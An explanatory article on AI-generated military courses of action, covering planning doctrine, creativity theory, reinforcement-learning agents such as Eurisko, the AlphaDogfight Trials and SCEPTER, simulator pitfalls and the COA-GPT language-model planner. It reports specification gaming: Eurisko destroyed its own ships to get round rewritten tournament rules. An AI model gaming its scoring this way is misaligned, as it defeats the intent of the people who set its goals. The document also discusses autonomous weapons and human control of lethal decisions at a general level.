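# Creative AI in Military Planning and the Ethics of Delegating Battlefield Decisions

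## Battle plans, creativity and degrees of machine control

In military planning, a commander and staff turn a mission into orders for their units. Early planning software applied rules written by experts. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from data or by trial and error, and some of them draft whole plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reports that several countries and defence organisations are building such systems, and that secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature they are. According to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the U.S. Army has spent several years trying out generative AI, which produces text and other material on request, in planning events and headquarters exercises. Planners want AI to make planning faster, and some also want it for ideas, since it might propose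 a plan that no officer on the staff would have thought of. Someone still has to judge and approve that plan, and take responsibility for the deaths it causes.

### Strategy, operations and tactics

Soldiers sort military decisions by scale. Strategy covers the purpose of a war and the large efforts meant to win it. Operations are the campaigns that serve the strategy, and tactics are how commanders use units in a particular fight.

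The Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944 involved strategy, operations and tactics. The American and British governments made the strategic decision to land an army in north-west Europe as part of defeating Germany. At the operational level, Allied headquarters planned where to land, in what order the divisions would come ashore, how to supply them and how to keep German reserves away. The tactical actions included the capture of a canal bridge at Bénouville, near Caen. Three gliders carrying British infantry landed beside it shortly after midnight on 6 June, and the men took it within minutes to stop German tanks from crossing and attacking the landing from the side. The bridge mattered only because of the larger plan, and the U.S. Army warns in its operations manual of October 2022 that tactical actions without such a context become disconnected and unfocused.

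The same manual splits strategy into a national and a theatre level, which makes four levels, and describes them as overlapping. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, traces the operational level in American doctrine to 1982 and argues that the model, which began as a way to link battles to military objectives, poorly explains how battles connect to national policy. The levels are still useful for judging machines because goals get harder to write down as the scale grows. A simulation can score whether a company still holds a bridge at dawn, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a landing will bring a government to surrender.

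### From a mission to an order

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides planning into seven steps, which American officers call the military decision-making process. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge.

The first step is receipt of the mission. The staff gathers maps and orders and calculates how much time is available. It should use no more than a third of that time and leave the rest to the units below. Next, during mission analysis, the staff identifies the stated and implied tasks in the division's order (seizing a bridge implies stopping the enemy from blowing it up) and studies the ground and the enemy. The commander issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result. The staff also writes the criteria for comparing plans before any plan exists, to remove one source of bias.

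Planners write courses of action in the third step. Each is a complete option for carrying out the mission and states which units do what, where and when. The planners sketch the terrain and the enemy, compare the strengths of the two sides, generate options and assign forces to each. They start from historical ratios of three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack and eighteen to one for the leading element of a penetration. They then check whether each draft is possible with the force's resources, is worth the losses or risk, solves the problem legally and ethically, differs significantly from the other options, and is complete. The commander hears a briefing and decides which drafts deserve more work.

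The fourth step, analysis, usually means testing the plan in a wargame, a simulated conflict. The wargame can be a conversation among a few leaders or a computer simulation. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. A legal adviser comments on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a force may use violence.

In the fifth step, the staff compares the surviving plans, often in a table of scores. The U.S. Army acknowledges that if planners simply rank the options on fuel used and casualties and add up the ranks, one gallon of fuel can count as much as one casualty. The commander chooses a plan in the sixth step, but may also alter one or reject them all and send the staff back to the third step. In the seventh step, the staff turns the chosen plan into a written order.

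Planners could use software at any of these points. In the design by Park and colleagues, a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including plans, on request) interprets existing operational plans during mission analysis, and other AI techniques help write, test and choose courses of action.

A machine with unusual ideas would matter most in the third step, where human staffs often cut corners. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), an Army guide, presents the process as a way to apply critical and creative thinking. But Brender (2025), who taught the process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* staffs that habitually wrote the one plan the commander wanted, plus two throwaways. Doctrine does permit a single course of action when time is very short. Brender argues for writing real alternatives because the rejected ones remain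 useful, either as fallback plans if circumstances change or as deception plans, which an enemy will believe since they could have worked. The Normandy landings fit his argument. Allied planners rejected a landing near Calais, then spent months persuading the German command that Calais was the target.

Software that drafts twenty options in a minute would help here only if the options differ. Twenty versions of the same frontal attack would fail the fourth of the Army's five questions, just as two throwaway options do.

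### What makes a plan creative

Definitions of creativity usually start from the work of the British philosopher Margaret Boden, who used computer models to study creative thinking. She called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) uses this definition as a test for AI systems. An idea is valuable if it is useful in its context. In war, a valuable plan achieves the mission with acceptable losses and within the law. An idea is more surprising the more it differs from what people expected, given what they knew.

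A creative plan, as the term is used here, is one that is effective and that competent human planners in the same position would be unlikely to propose. Both conditions are necessary, since it is easy to generate plans that nobody would propose because they would fail. Boden, as *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) explains, distinguished between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new in history, but neither standard fits military planning perfectly. A plan that is new to an officer who has read little may be routine to every other officer, and a brigade gains nothing from knowing that no army has tried its plan before.

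Boden also described three ways in which creative ideas arise. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns them into search procedures for language models and distinguishes them by what changes: the material that goes into a solution, the solution itself, or the rules that determine which solutions count.

**Combinational creativity** joins familiar things in an unfamiliar way. For the Normandy beaches, British engineers fitted ordinary tanks with folding bridges, chains that beat mines out of the ground, and canvas screens that let the tanks float. The U.S. Army routinely asks for this kind of thinking and calls it combined arms. Leaders keep combining capabilities in new ways so that an enemy who defends against one is exposed to another.

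**Exploratory creativity** searches a set of possibilities whose rules stay fixed. For example, the Allies needed beaches within reach of fighter aircraft based in England. Calais was the obvious choice, but Normandy also met that rule and had weaker defences. A planning technique in the U.S. Army guide works the same way. Planners list every offensive and defensive task and every form of manoeuvre, then keep those that the ground, the enemy and the available forces allow. A computer can work through such a list without the fatigue that affects human staff.

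**Transformational creativity** changes the rules that define which plans are possible. Planners had assumed that an invading army must capture a port early to land enough supplies. A raid on the defended port of Dieppe in 1942 failed with heavy losses. For the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies dropped the assumption, built two harbours in sections and towed them across the Channel. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes Boden's view that only this kind of creativity allows the most radical surprises. Its results are not guaranteed to be valuable, though, and a storm wrecked one of the two harbours that same month.

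Whether machines can manage the third kind is in dispute. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three. In 2023 the authors of *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* disagreed about the systems of that time, which in their view could at most combine and explore, because they learned from a fixed body of examples. <br>

Wilcox and Metcalf, who teach and run wargames at the U.S. Army War College, extend the doubt to military planning. They argue that command decisions require guesses about unprecedented situations, which a model that works from patterns in old data cannot make. Their evidence for this is one exercise from July 2025, in which student strategists used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to help write American policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never mentioned Taiwan, and it never came up in the software's output.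 Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and because the students made the same omission, it is weak evidence of a limit specific to machines. By contrast, Major Michael B. Kim of the U.S. Army hoped that millions of simulated battles would yield a military counterpart to move 37, the strange and winning move that the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016.

The definition of a creative plan applies to the plan, not to what goes on inside the machine, so a staff can test whether a plan meets it. A commander does not need to settle whether computers can "really" be creative, which Boden regarded as a philosophical question without a clear answer.

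Surprise is valuable in its own right in war because the enemy prepares for what he expects. The U.S. Army counts it among nine principles of war and defines it as striking at a time, in a place or in a manner for which the enemy is unprepared. Forces in the wrong place must move before they can fight, which takes time and may open new gaps in the defense. The German command kept strong forces around Calais for weeks after the Normandy landing, waiting for an attack that never came.

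A plan that surprises the commander who receives it may, however, be just what the enemy has prepared for. An unfamiliar plan also works against simplicity, another of the nine principles, because subordinate units have to understand their part quickly and under fire. It is harder to check as well, because the officers reviewing it have less experience to compare it with.

### Handing over the plan and handing over the attack

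An army can delegate planning, attack, or both to machines. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or plans and leaves the decision to a person. Park and colleagues cite reports that the U.S. military has built Claude, a language model from Anthropic, into one such system, the Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and rank potential targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some munitions, for example, circle over an area after launch, search for the signals of an air-defence radar and dive on the source.

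A flawed recommendation from planning software does harm only if a person accepts it, but one accepted plan can commit thousands of soldiers and shape hundreds of attacks. An autonomous weapon acts on its own errors, usually within a smaller area and a shorter time. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an intermediate case they call agentic staff processing, in which software makes staff decisions by itself in pursuit of an objective. Such software might reroute supplies or reassign units, which goes beyond decision support even if it never fires a weapon.

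Three phrases describe the person's role relative to the "loop", the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

- With a **human in the loop**, the machine waits for a person to decide on each attack.
- With a **human on the loop**, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry guns that work this way against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each burst.
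- With a **human out of the loop**, the machine attacks and no person supervises it or can step in.

People also use phrases such as "in the loop" for planning software, which causes confusion unless they specify which decision they mean. Suppose a commander reads and approves a machine-made plan that sends loitering munitions over a road for six hours. The commander was in the loop for the plan, but nobody is in the loop for the decision to strike any particular vehicle. The phrase also doesn't indicate how much the person understands. An officer who presses "approve" after a few seconds is as fully in the loop as one who has studied the target all morning, which is one reason many critics prefer to demand meaningful human control.

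The law of war (international humanitarian law) limits an attack whatever part a machine plays in it. The principle of distinction requires a force to aim attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if planners expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including every feasible step to verify targets and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm.

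For states that have joined it, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The duty therefore applies to the officers who draft a course of action as well as the commander who approves it, even when software wrote the first draft.

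## How machines discover tactics through simulated combat

Software that produces battle plans usually either draws on patterns in written text, as large language models do, or fights a simulated battle thousands or millions of times and keeps whatever wins. Simulated fighting is more likely to produce plans that no officer would propose, because a program that learns from results does not have to imitate anyone. However, its plans can be no better than the simulation.

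### States, actions and scores

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Suppose a program commands a simulated battalion that has to seize a bridge. At every step, the program receives a description of the state, which might include each platoon's location, its remaining ammunition and the enemy positions it has spotted. The program then picks an action, such as moving a platoon one square north or opening fire. The simulator calculates the new state and returns a reward, a number that is positive for good results and negative for bad ones.

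The program's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the aim of training as a policy that earns the highest total reward over a whole game, which may mean accepting a loss now for a gain later. In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the largest expected total score:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

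Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E means the average over many games, since which shells hit depends on chance. The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.99, a point that arrives a hundred steps later is worth a little over a third of a point now.

For example, suppose the simulator awards 10 points for taking the bridge and subtracts 1 for each platoon lost, with γ set to 1 so that time does not matter. A direct assault takes the bridge in six games out of ten and loses three platoons on average, for an expected total of 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3. A march through a marsh takes the bridge in only five games out of ten but loses one platoon on average, for 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The program therefore chooses the marsh, even if every officer on the staff would have dismissed it as impassable. If the programmers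 had subtracted only a quarter of a point per platoon, the direct assault would have scored higher, 5.25 to 4.75.

At the start of training, the program acts almost at random. After each batch of games, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better totals than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far one batch can change the policy, so that a few lucky games do not undo what the program learned from earlier ones.

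A program that earns points only for winning may play for a long time without winning once, leaving it nothing to learn from. One remedy is reward shaping, in which programmers add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind an enemy aircraft. DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour, and that it limits what the program can discover because the programmers have written part of the answer in advance. The researchers preferred to start with an easy version of the task and make it harder each time the program won often enough.

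Chance and colleagues tried a bonus for curiosity instead. A separate neural network (software that learns by adjusting many numerical connections) predicts the state that will follow each action. The program earns more the further the prediction is from what then happens:

bonus = | predicted next state − actual next state |

The predicting network keeps learning too, so the bonus for a situation disappears once the program has encountered it many times. The bonus leads the program to explore parts of the simulation it has not yet tried, and the ordinary score measures whether exploring them helped.

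### Self-play and move 37

A program also needs an opponent to train against. If programmers write a fixed one, the program learns to beat it and then stops improving. In self-play, the program fights copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

The company DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo combined self-play with search. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. Another network estimated who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search a tree of moves and replies, concentrating on the branches that looked best.

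In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's. Strong players mostly use the third and fourth lines at that stage, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take the territory beneath it. AlphaGo's network trained on human games estimated a probability of about one in ten thousand that a person would play there. The human games influenced where AlphaGo's search looked first, but it chose the move based on its estimate of who would win. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

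Move 37 therefore fits the definition of a creative plan. The discovery was also unusually safe to trust, because AlphaGo's simulation was identical to the real game. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a computer can reproduce them perfectly.

### Five platoons and three hills

Commanders rarely see the whole battlefield, and each side has to commit its forces before it knows what the other has done. This affects which strategies are good.

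In the game of Colonel Blotto, two commanders each have five platoons and secretly divide them among three hills. Whoever sends more platoons to a hill takes it, and whoever takes more hills wins. The plan (2,2,1) sends two platoons to the first hill, two to the second and one to the third. It looks sensible, but it loses to (0,3,2), which takes the second and third hills.

| Match | First hill | Second hill | Third hill | Winner |
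|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3,2) against (2,2,1) | loses 0–2 | wins 3–2 | wins 2–1 | (0,3,2) |
| (1,0,4) against (0,3,2) | wins 1–0 | loses 0–3 | wins 4–2 | (1,0,4) |
| (2,2,1) against (1,0,4) | wins 2–1 | wins 2–0 | loses 1–4 | (2,2,1) |

Each plan can be beaten by another, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a commander who always uses the same plan will lose to any enemy who notices.

The way out is to choose at random, and the arithmetic shows in what proportions. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose a commander plays (2,2,1) with probability a, (0,3,2) with probability b and (1,0,4) with probability c. The commander's average score is then

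- b − c against an enemy who plays (2,2,1),
- c − a against an enemy who plays (0,3,2),
- a − b against an enemy who plays (1,0,4).

These three numbers always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative. An enemy who has worked out the commander's habits will choose the plan that produces the negative score. All three are zero only when a, b and c are each one third. Mixing the plans equally therefore guarantees an average score of zero, and no other mixture of the three can guarantee as much. The commander must also choose at random, because an enemy can learn to predict a fixed rotation through the plans.

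This is hard to reconcile with the staff practice of recommending whichever course of action scores best, because an enemy who can do the same calculations, or who has bought similar software, can predict the choice.

Equal mixing is also best only among these three plans. There are 21 ways to divide five platoons among three hills, and one of them, (2,0,3), beats (0,3,2) and draws with the other two plans. An enemy who uses it gains an average of a third of a point per battle against a commander who mixes the three plans equally. Unpredictability therefore protects a commander only against enemies who choose from the same list, and a machine that searches all 21 divisions will find (2,0,3).

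Self-play can get caught in the same circle. A program that trains only against its latest version might go from (2,2,1) to (0,3,2), then to (1,0,4), and back to (2,2,1), beating its predecessor every time and learning nothing. The training system that DeMay and colleagues describe avoids this by keeping a library of old versions. The newest version plays against a selection from the library, facing stronger opponents more often, and the system rates every version the way chess federations rate players. When the newest version wins a large enough share of its games, the system adds a copy to the library and training continues.

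### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981, long before self-play became common, a program called Eurisko won a wargame with machine-made tactics. Eurisko, written by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, tried out rules of thumb and used further rules, rather than reinforcement learning, to change the ones that worked badly.

Lenat entered Eurisko in the national championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, held in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend. Each entrant designed a fleet on a budget of one trillion imaginary credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that a designer had to weigh some fifty factors for a single ship, including its armour, fuel, weapons and engines. There were far too many combinations to try by hand. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles, and Lenat reviewed the results and steered it away from dead ends.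 The resulting fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of one design. They were lightly armoured, carried many small weapons and barely moved. The fleet won the championship.

The organisers rewrote the rules extensively for 1982, and Eurisko won again with much the same approach. It had found that the rules allowed a fleet to destroy its own ships, which got round the new restrictions. The game's ships had no crews, so destroying them killed no one. The officials said they would abolish the tournament if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it. Blowing up one's own ships is an early example of specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who designed the scoring did not want.

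How much Eurisko contributed is debatable. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited eight teams to build agents (programs that choose their own actions) for close-range fights between simulated F-16 fighters. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled to stay in the air. The final was held online over three days in August 2020. An agent from Heron Systems, a small company with no tradition of defence work, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 and then fought a human pilot.

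The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He lost all five fights. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, he never fired a shot.

In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron's developers explained that they trained the agent for about five weeks, over billions of simulated dogfights, against a league of 102 other agents. These agents had different rewards, ways of controlling the aircraft and network designs, so no single trick worked against them all. The resulting agent turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired head-on and broke away at the last moment, sometimes coming within 100 feet of a collision.

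American pilots hold practice fights under safety rules that keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out attacks from nearly straight ahead. The rules would not apply in a war, but Banger told Aviation Week that years of following them build habits, and that the agent had exploited his. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the distance also has a practical purpose, because a pilot who destroys an enemy from very close may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. DeMay and colleagues do not mention wreckage in their account of the simulator.

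The simulation favoured the agent in other ways:

- The agent knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft at all times.
- Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset. He was spared the crushing forces of hard turns, but he also lacked the feel of a real aircraft.
- There was no gun as such. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, so the agent never had to learn when to pull the trigger.
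- Each fight involved one aircraft against one, with no missiles and no other forces nearby.

The rules favoured Banger in one way, by letting him learn during the match but not the agents. He used this advantage in the fifth fight by diving towards the minimum permitted altitude, because earlier versions of Heron's agent had often lost fights by flying below it. Heron had spent its last months of training working to correct that weakness. The dive prolonged the fight, but Banger still lost.

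The five victories are strong evidence of precise flying and aiming, and weaker evidence of tactical invention. Heron's lead developer credited the success largely to smooth control. His agent adjusted the aircraft about ten times a second, while rivals seemed to make fifty adjustments, and it kept its nose on the target while theirs wobbled. A head-on gun attack is a good tactic for a pilot who can hold an aim to within a degree while closing at hundreds of metres a second, but it is still a bad one for most humans. Whether a plan works can depend on who carries it out, which matters when a machine writes plans for people. One of DARPA's commentators gave a fair verdict on the day in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works."

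### Agents in real aircraft

Since then agents have flown real aircraft, with a human pilot aboard to take over if something goes wrong. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the U.S. Air Force had rebuilt for experiments, in a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

The next step was combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. The German company Helsing (2025) trained an agent, Centaur, through self-play and installed it in a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Centaur flew three times over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June 2025, and by the third flight it was facing a crewed Gripen D. It flew the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the missiles were simulated, that a radar aircraft gave both sides extra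 targeting data, and that the testers cut off outside command data in some runs to test Centaur without it. Helsing claims that Centaur gains decades of virtual experience in as little as 24 hours and already controls an aircraft at human level. Its announcement gave no win-loss record against the Gripen D.

In April 2026, an agent in the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) stresses that the agent steered by live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had used simulated targets. An intercept means flying into a good position to attack, so these flights tested less of a fight than the 2023 dogfight did, but the agent had more realistic information. In July, DARPA (2026) reported that an agent had flown an ordinary F-16 with an add-on kit that lets the pilot switch between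 human and AI control. The kit matters mainly for cost, because the Air Force has one X-62A and hundreds of ordinary F-16s.

In November, Saab announced that it had flown its own AI agent on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range (Airforce Technology, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Saab told Shephard Media that the technology could enter operational testing or use within months (*Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*). Helsing intends Centaur to fly the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing*), so there will be no safety pilot on board.

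### Planning for a whole force

A dogfighting agent flies one aircraft, but reinforcement learning can also do a small version of a military staff's job of coordinating many different units. Chance and colleagues at the British firm Frazer-Nash built Red Force Response for a British defence research project. The tool plays the enemy, which military planners by convention call Red, so that a commander on their own side, Blue, can see how Red might defeat a plan before anyone carries it out.

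In the air scenario, Blue tanks protected by anti-aircraft missiles advance on two bridges, and Red must destroy the tanks before they arrive. Red has strike aircraft, fighters, aircraft that attack air defences, a jamming aircraft, a frigate, tanks and a reconnaissance satellite. Every ten seconds of simulated time, each Red unit either moves two kilometres or uses its weapon or countermeasure. Each unit has only the information that its own sensors and communications provide. Red earns a point for each Blue unit it destroys and another for destroying all the tanks, minus a small penalty for time. Chance and colleagues rewarded results rather than methods to leave room for unfamiliar plans.

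Training and testing took about 16 hours on a rented cloud computer. The trained agent won 91 per cent of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27 per cent for a plan defined by a human user.

Replays and maps of where the aircraft had flown showed how the agent did it. Red's aircraft waited just outside the range of Blue's missiles until all the aircraft assigned to attack air defences had arrived. Those aircraft then attacked together, and the strike aircraft followed behind them. Red's fighters gathered in the south-west of the map to hunt the Blue aircraft assigned to destroy the ground station for Red's satellite. Red did better in campaigns where the satellite kept reporting, so the agent had learned to protect the station, although protecting it was not part of the score.

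Massing aircraft against air defences is standard practice in modern air forces. Guarding the ground station is cleverer, but an experienced officer might well have thought of it. Chance and colleagues call the plans novel and say they judge novelty by the diversity of the agent's actions, but they report no measurement of that diversity. They used the curiosity bonus only in a separate coastal scenario, where Red defends a strip of land against tanks and a frigate that follow a fixed plan. The agent trained on both the bonus and the ordinary score won 85 per cent of its games. It outperformed an agent trained on the ordinary score alone by 18 per cent and one trained on curiosity alone by 14 per cent. The agent trained on curiosity alone improved fastest at first but could not keep winning.

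That result supports curiosity as a training aid, but the bonus is a poor test of whether a plan is creative. It rewards whatever the predicting network has not seen, and the network starts out having seen nothing, so even a flanking attack that every cadet learns would earn it. A proper test would be to have several experienced officers write plans for the same scenario and check whether any of them resembled the machine's. Their plans would also make the 91 per cent figure easier to judge, since Chance and colleagues compare the agent with a single human plan and do not say who wrote it or how much time that person had.

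### SCEPTER and the problem of scale

Red Force Response handles about 20 units on each side. A real campaign involves thousands, and each new unit multiplies the number of possible situations. DARPA's programme for this problem is the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER). According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, the agency aims for machine-made strategies that can compete with human ones in planning real warfare, and wants courses of action that are novel and surprising.

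Software first searches a simplified model of the conflict, then passes a few of the best plans to slower, more detailed military simulators and to human reviewers. DARPA reports scenarios with up to 10,000 agents that run between 10,000 and 100,000 times faster than real time. At the lower speed, simulating a week of war takes about a minute. The programme also develops ways to measure the quality of plans automatically, because people can review only a handful.

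DARPA hired three organisations to simplify the conflict in different ways, as Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI* reported in 2023. Charles River Analytics combines machine learning with rules of thumb from human experts, much as a driver considers left, right and straight on but ignores the angles in between. Parallax Advanced Research asks experts to draw flowcharts of what could happen and what each side could do next, and its software then explores the paths. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew a flowchart with almost a thousand events. BAE Systems runs existing military simulators, trains a simpler imitation of them on the results, and then searches the imitation.

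Each of these makes the search possible by leaving things out, and people's choices about what to leave out limit the kind of creativity to expect. Software that explores the sergeant's flowchart may find a path he never noticed, but it cannot take an option he did not draw. In Boden's terms, it can explore but has little chance to transform. One of Parallax's scientists explained the flowcharts with the nursery rhyme in which a spider frightens Miss Muffet away from her food. Among her options he listed eating the spider, an idea he had in the fifth grade. The software could consider that option only because he had thought of it. BAE's imitation has a similar weakness. If it drops a detail that seems trivial, such as the time a ferry needs to turn round, every plan that depends on the ferry disappears or looks better than it is.

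When the contracts began, the manager of DARPA's SCEPTER programme said the work was still at the stage of asking whether the approach could possibly succeed. DARPA's description of SCEPTER since then gives search speeds but no win rates or comparison with human planners, so it does not show whether any of the many plans the software can examine are good.

### From the simulator to the battlefield

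The most obvious difference between a simulator and a war is information. Heron's agent had perfect data, and its tactics depended on it. At 3,000 feet, a cone one degree wide is about 52 feet across, roughly the length of an F-16, so an error of that size in the enemy's position would spoil the shot. Real sensors make such errors all the time. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes their data as ambiguous, incomplete and noisy, and explains that test aircraft usually fly on simulated feeds so that engineers can study one problem at a time. The April 2026 flights used live sensors instead, but against a single jet. Fighting many enemies who jam, hide and send up decoys is much harder. DARPA's manager for this research said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war.

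A human enemy also changes. In the coastal scenario the Blue tanks followed the same plan in every game, and Red had millions of steps of practice against it. Self-play produces tougher opponents, but they all come from the same training and can share its blind spots. Lee Sedol found one in his fourth game against AlphaGo. He played a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as move 37, AlphaGo then played badly, and Lee won. Blind spots can also be much larger. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. He played in the corners as a distraction while he slowly encircled a large group of its stones, a manoeuvre that a decent club player would have noticed. Researchers had discovered the weakness by training another program to beat KataGo. An army that captures or steals a copy of its enemy's planning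 software could find weaknesses in the same way.

Errors in the model of terrain and weapons are harder to see, because plans that rely on them still work in the simulator. The simulator behind the figure of 91 per cent leaves out fuel, fatigue, morale and maintenance, as Chance and colleagues acknowledge. In the winning plan, aircraft waited outside missile range for the others to arrive, which carried no penalty because simulated aircraft burn no fuel. Small errors also compound. If a plan needs ten things to go right and the simulator gives each a 99 per cent chance, the plan should succeed about nine times in ten. If the true chance of each is 95 per cent, it succeeds about six times in ten.

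Searching through many plans makes this worse. If software drafts a thousand plans that would each win half the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by up to 20 percentage points in either direction, the top-ranked plan will show a win rate of about 70 per cent. It ranks first because the simulator overestimated it most, and it would still win only half the time. The more plans the software examines, the more likely it is to pick one that the simulator badly overrates. The risk is greatest for unfamiliar plans, because armies have tried the familiar ones in exercises and wars, giving the people who build simulators the chance to correct errors in how they are scored.

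A staff can look for such errors before it trusts a plan. It can run the plan again with worse weather, slower reloading and an enemy who behaves differently, and reject it if small changes make it fail. It can also test the plan in a different simulator, as SCEPTER does in its second stage, although this catches only the mistakes that the two simulators do not share. A field exercise with real units tests more than either method, but foreign intelligence services may be able to watch it, which could spoil a plan that depends on surprise.

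## How language models draft courses of action

Reinforcement learning produces a program for one kind of simulated battle. If the enemy adds a battalion or a bridge collapses, the programmers may have to train it again. A large language model needs no new training for each mission, because a staff can describe the mission in words and ask for a plan. The model writes the plan by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment of text. This makes it quick and flexible, but its plans may not be creative, since likely continuations tend to resemble what people have already written.

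### COA-GPT from prompt to simulation

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planning assistant they developed at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and a related model that also accepts images, rather than training their own. They added military knowledge only through the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

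The first part of the prompt stays the same for every mission. It gives the model the role of a commander's assistant and a few lines of doctrine that name six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and infiltration), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It also lists the only two orders the model may give a unit, which are to move to a point, fighting whatever it meets on the way, and to attack one particular enemy unit. The model must give every friendly unit an order and, for each course of action, explain how the plan meets the Army's usual tests, such as being feasible and different from the other options.

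The staff then adds the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the test scenario, a task force had to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective called Lion. The written terrain description consisted of the river's course and the exit coordinates of four bridges. Each of the 16 friendly and 17 enemy units had a line of data with its identification number, type, side and position. In some tests, the model also received a satellite picture with the units marked on it.

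The model can return several options within seconds. Each has a name, a short description of the strategy and an order for every unit. Software draws the orders as arrows on a map. The commander picks an option and types corrections in ordinary English, and the model rewrites the plan. Once the commander approves it, the software translates the orders into commands for a simulator, runs the battle several times and reports the score and losses.

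The simulator was a modified version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, with altered siege tanks standing in for the Army's Abrams tanks.

### The 2024 experiment and the 2026 trial

Goecks and Waytowich tested variants of COA-GPT with and without images and with zero, one or two rounds of human correction. They generated five plans for each variant and ran each plan ten times. Plans gained points for river crossings and kills and lost points for losses. They compared the scores with those of a human expert and of programs trained by reinforcement learning, the strongest of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. On average, COA-GPT scored higher than all of these programs, even when it worked from text alone without human correction. Corrections raised its scores further, and the best variant finished 3.4 per cent below the human expert's average.

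Each variant's average over fifty battles depends mainly on five plans, because StarCraft II has little randomness and ten runs of the same plan turn out much alike. The enemy also followed a script, with ground units defending three crossings from fixed positions and an aviation unit flying a fixed patrol.

The human corrections were the same two instructions every time. The second was to send the scout alone to one bridge, split all other units except the aviation into two groups, and advance those groups on the enemy's two artillery units. Much of the plan in the variants that received this instruction therefore came from the person who wrote it.

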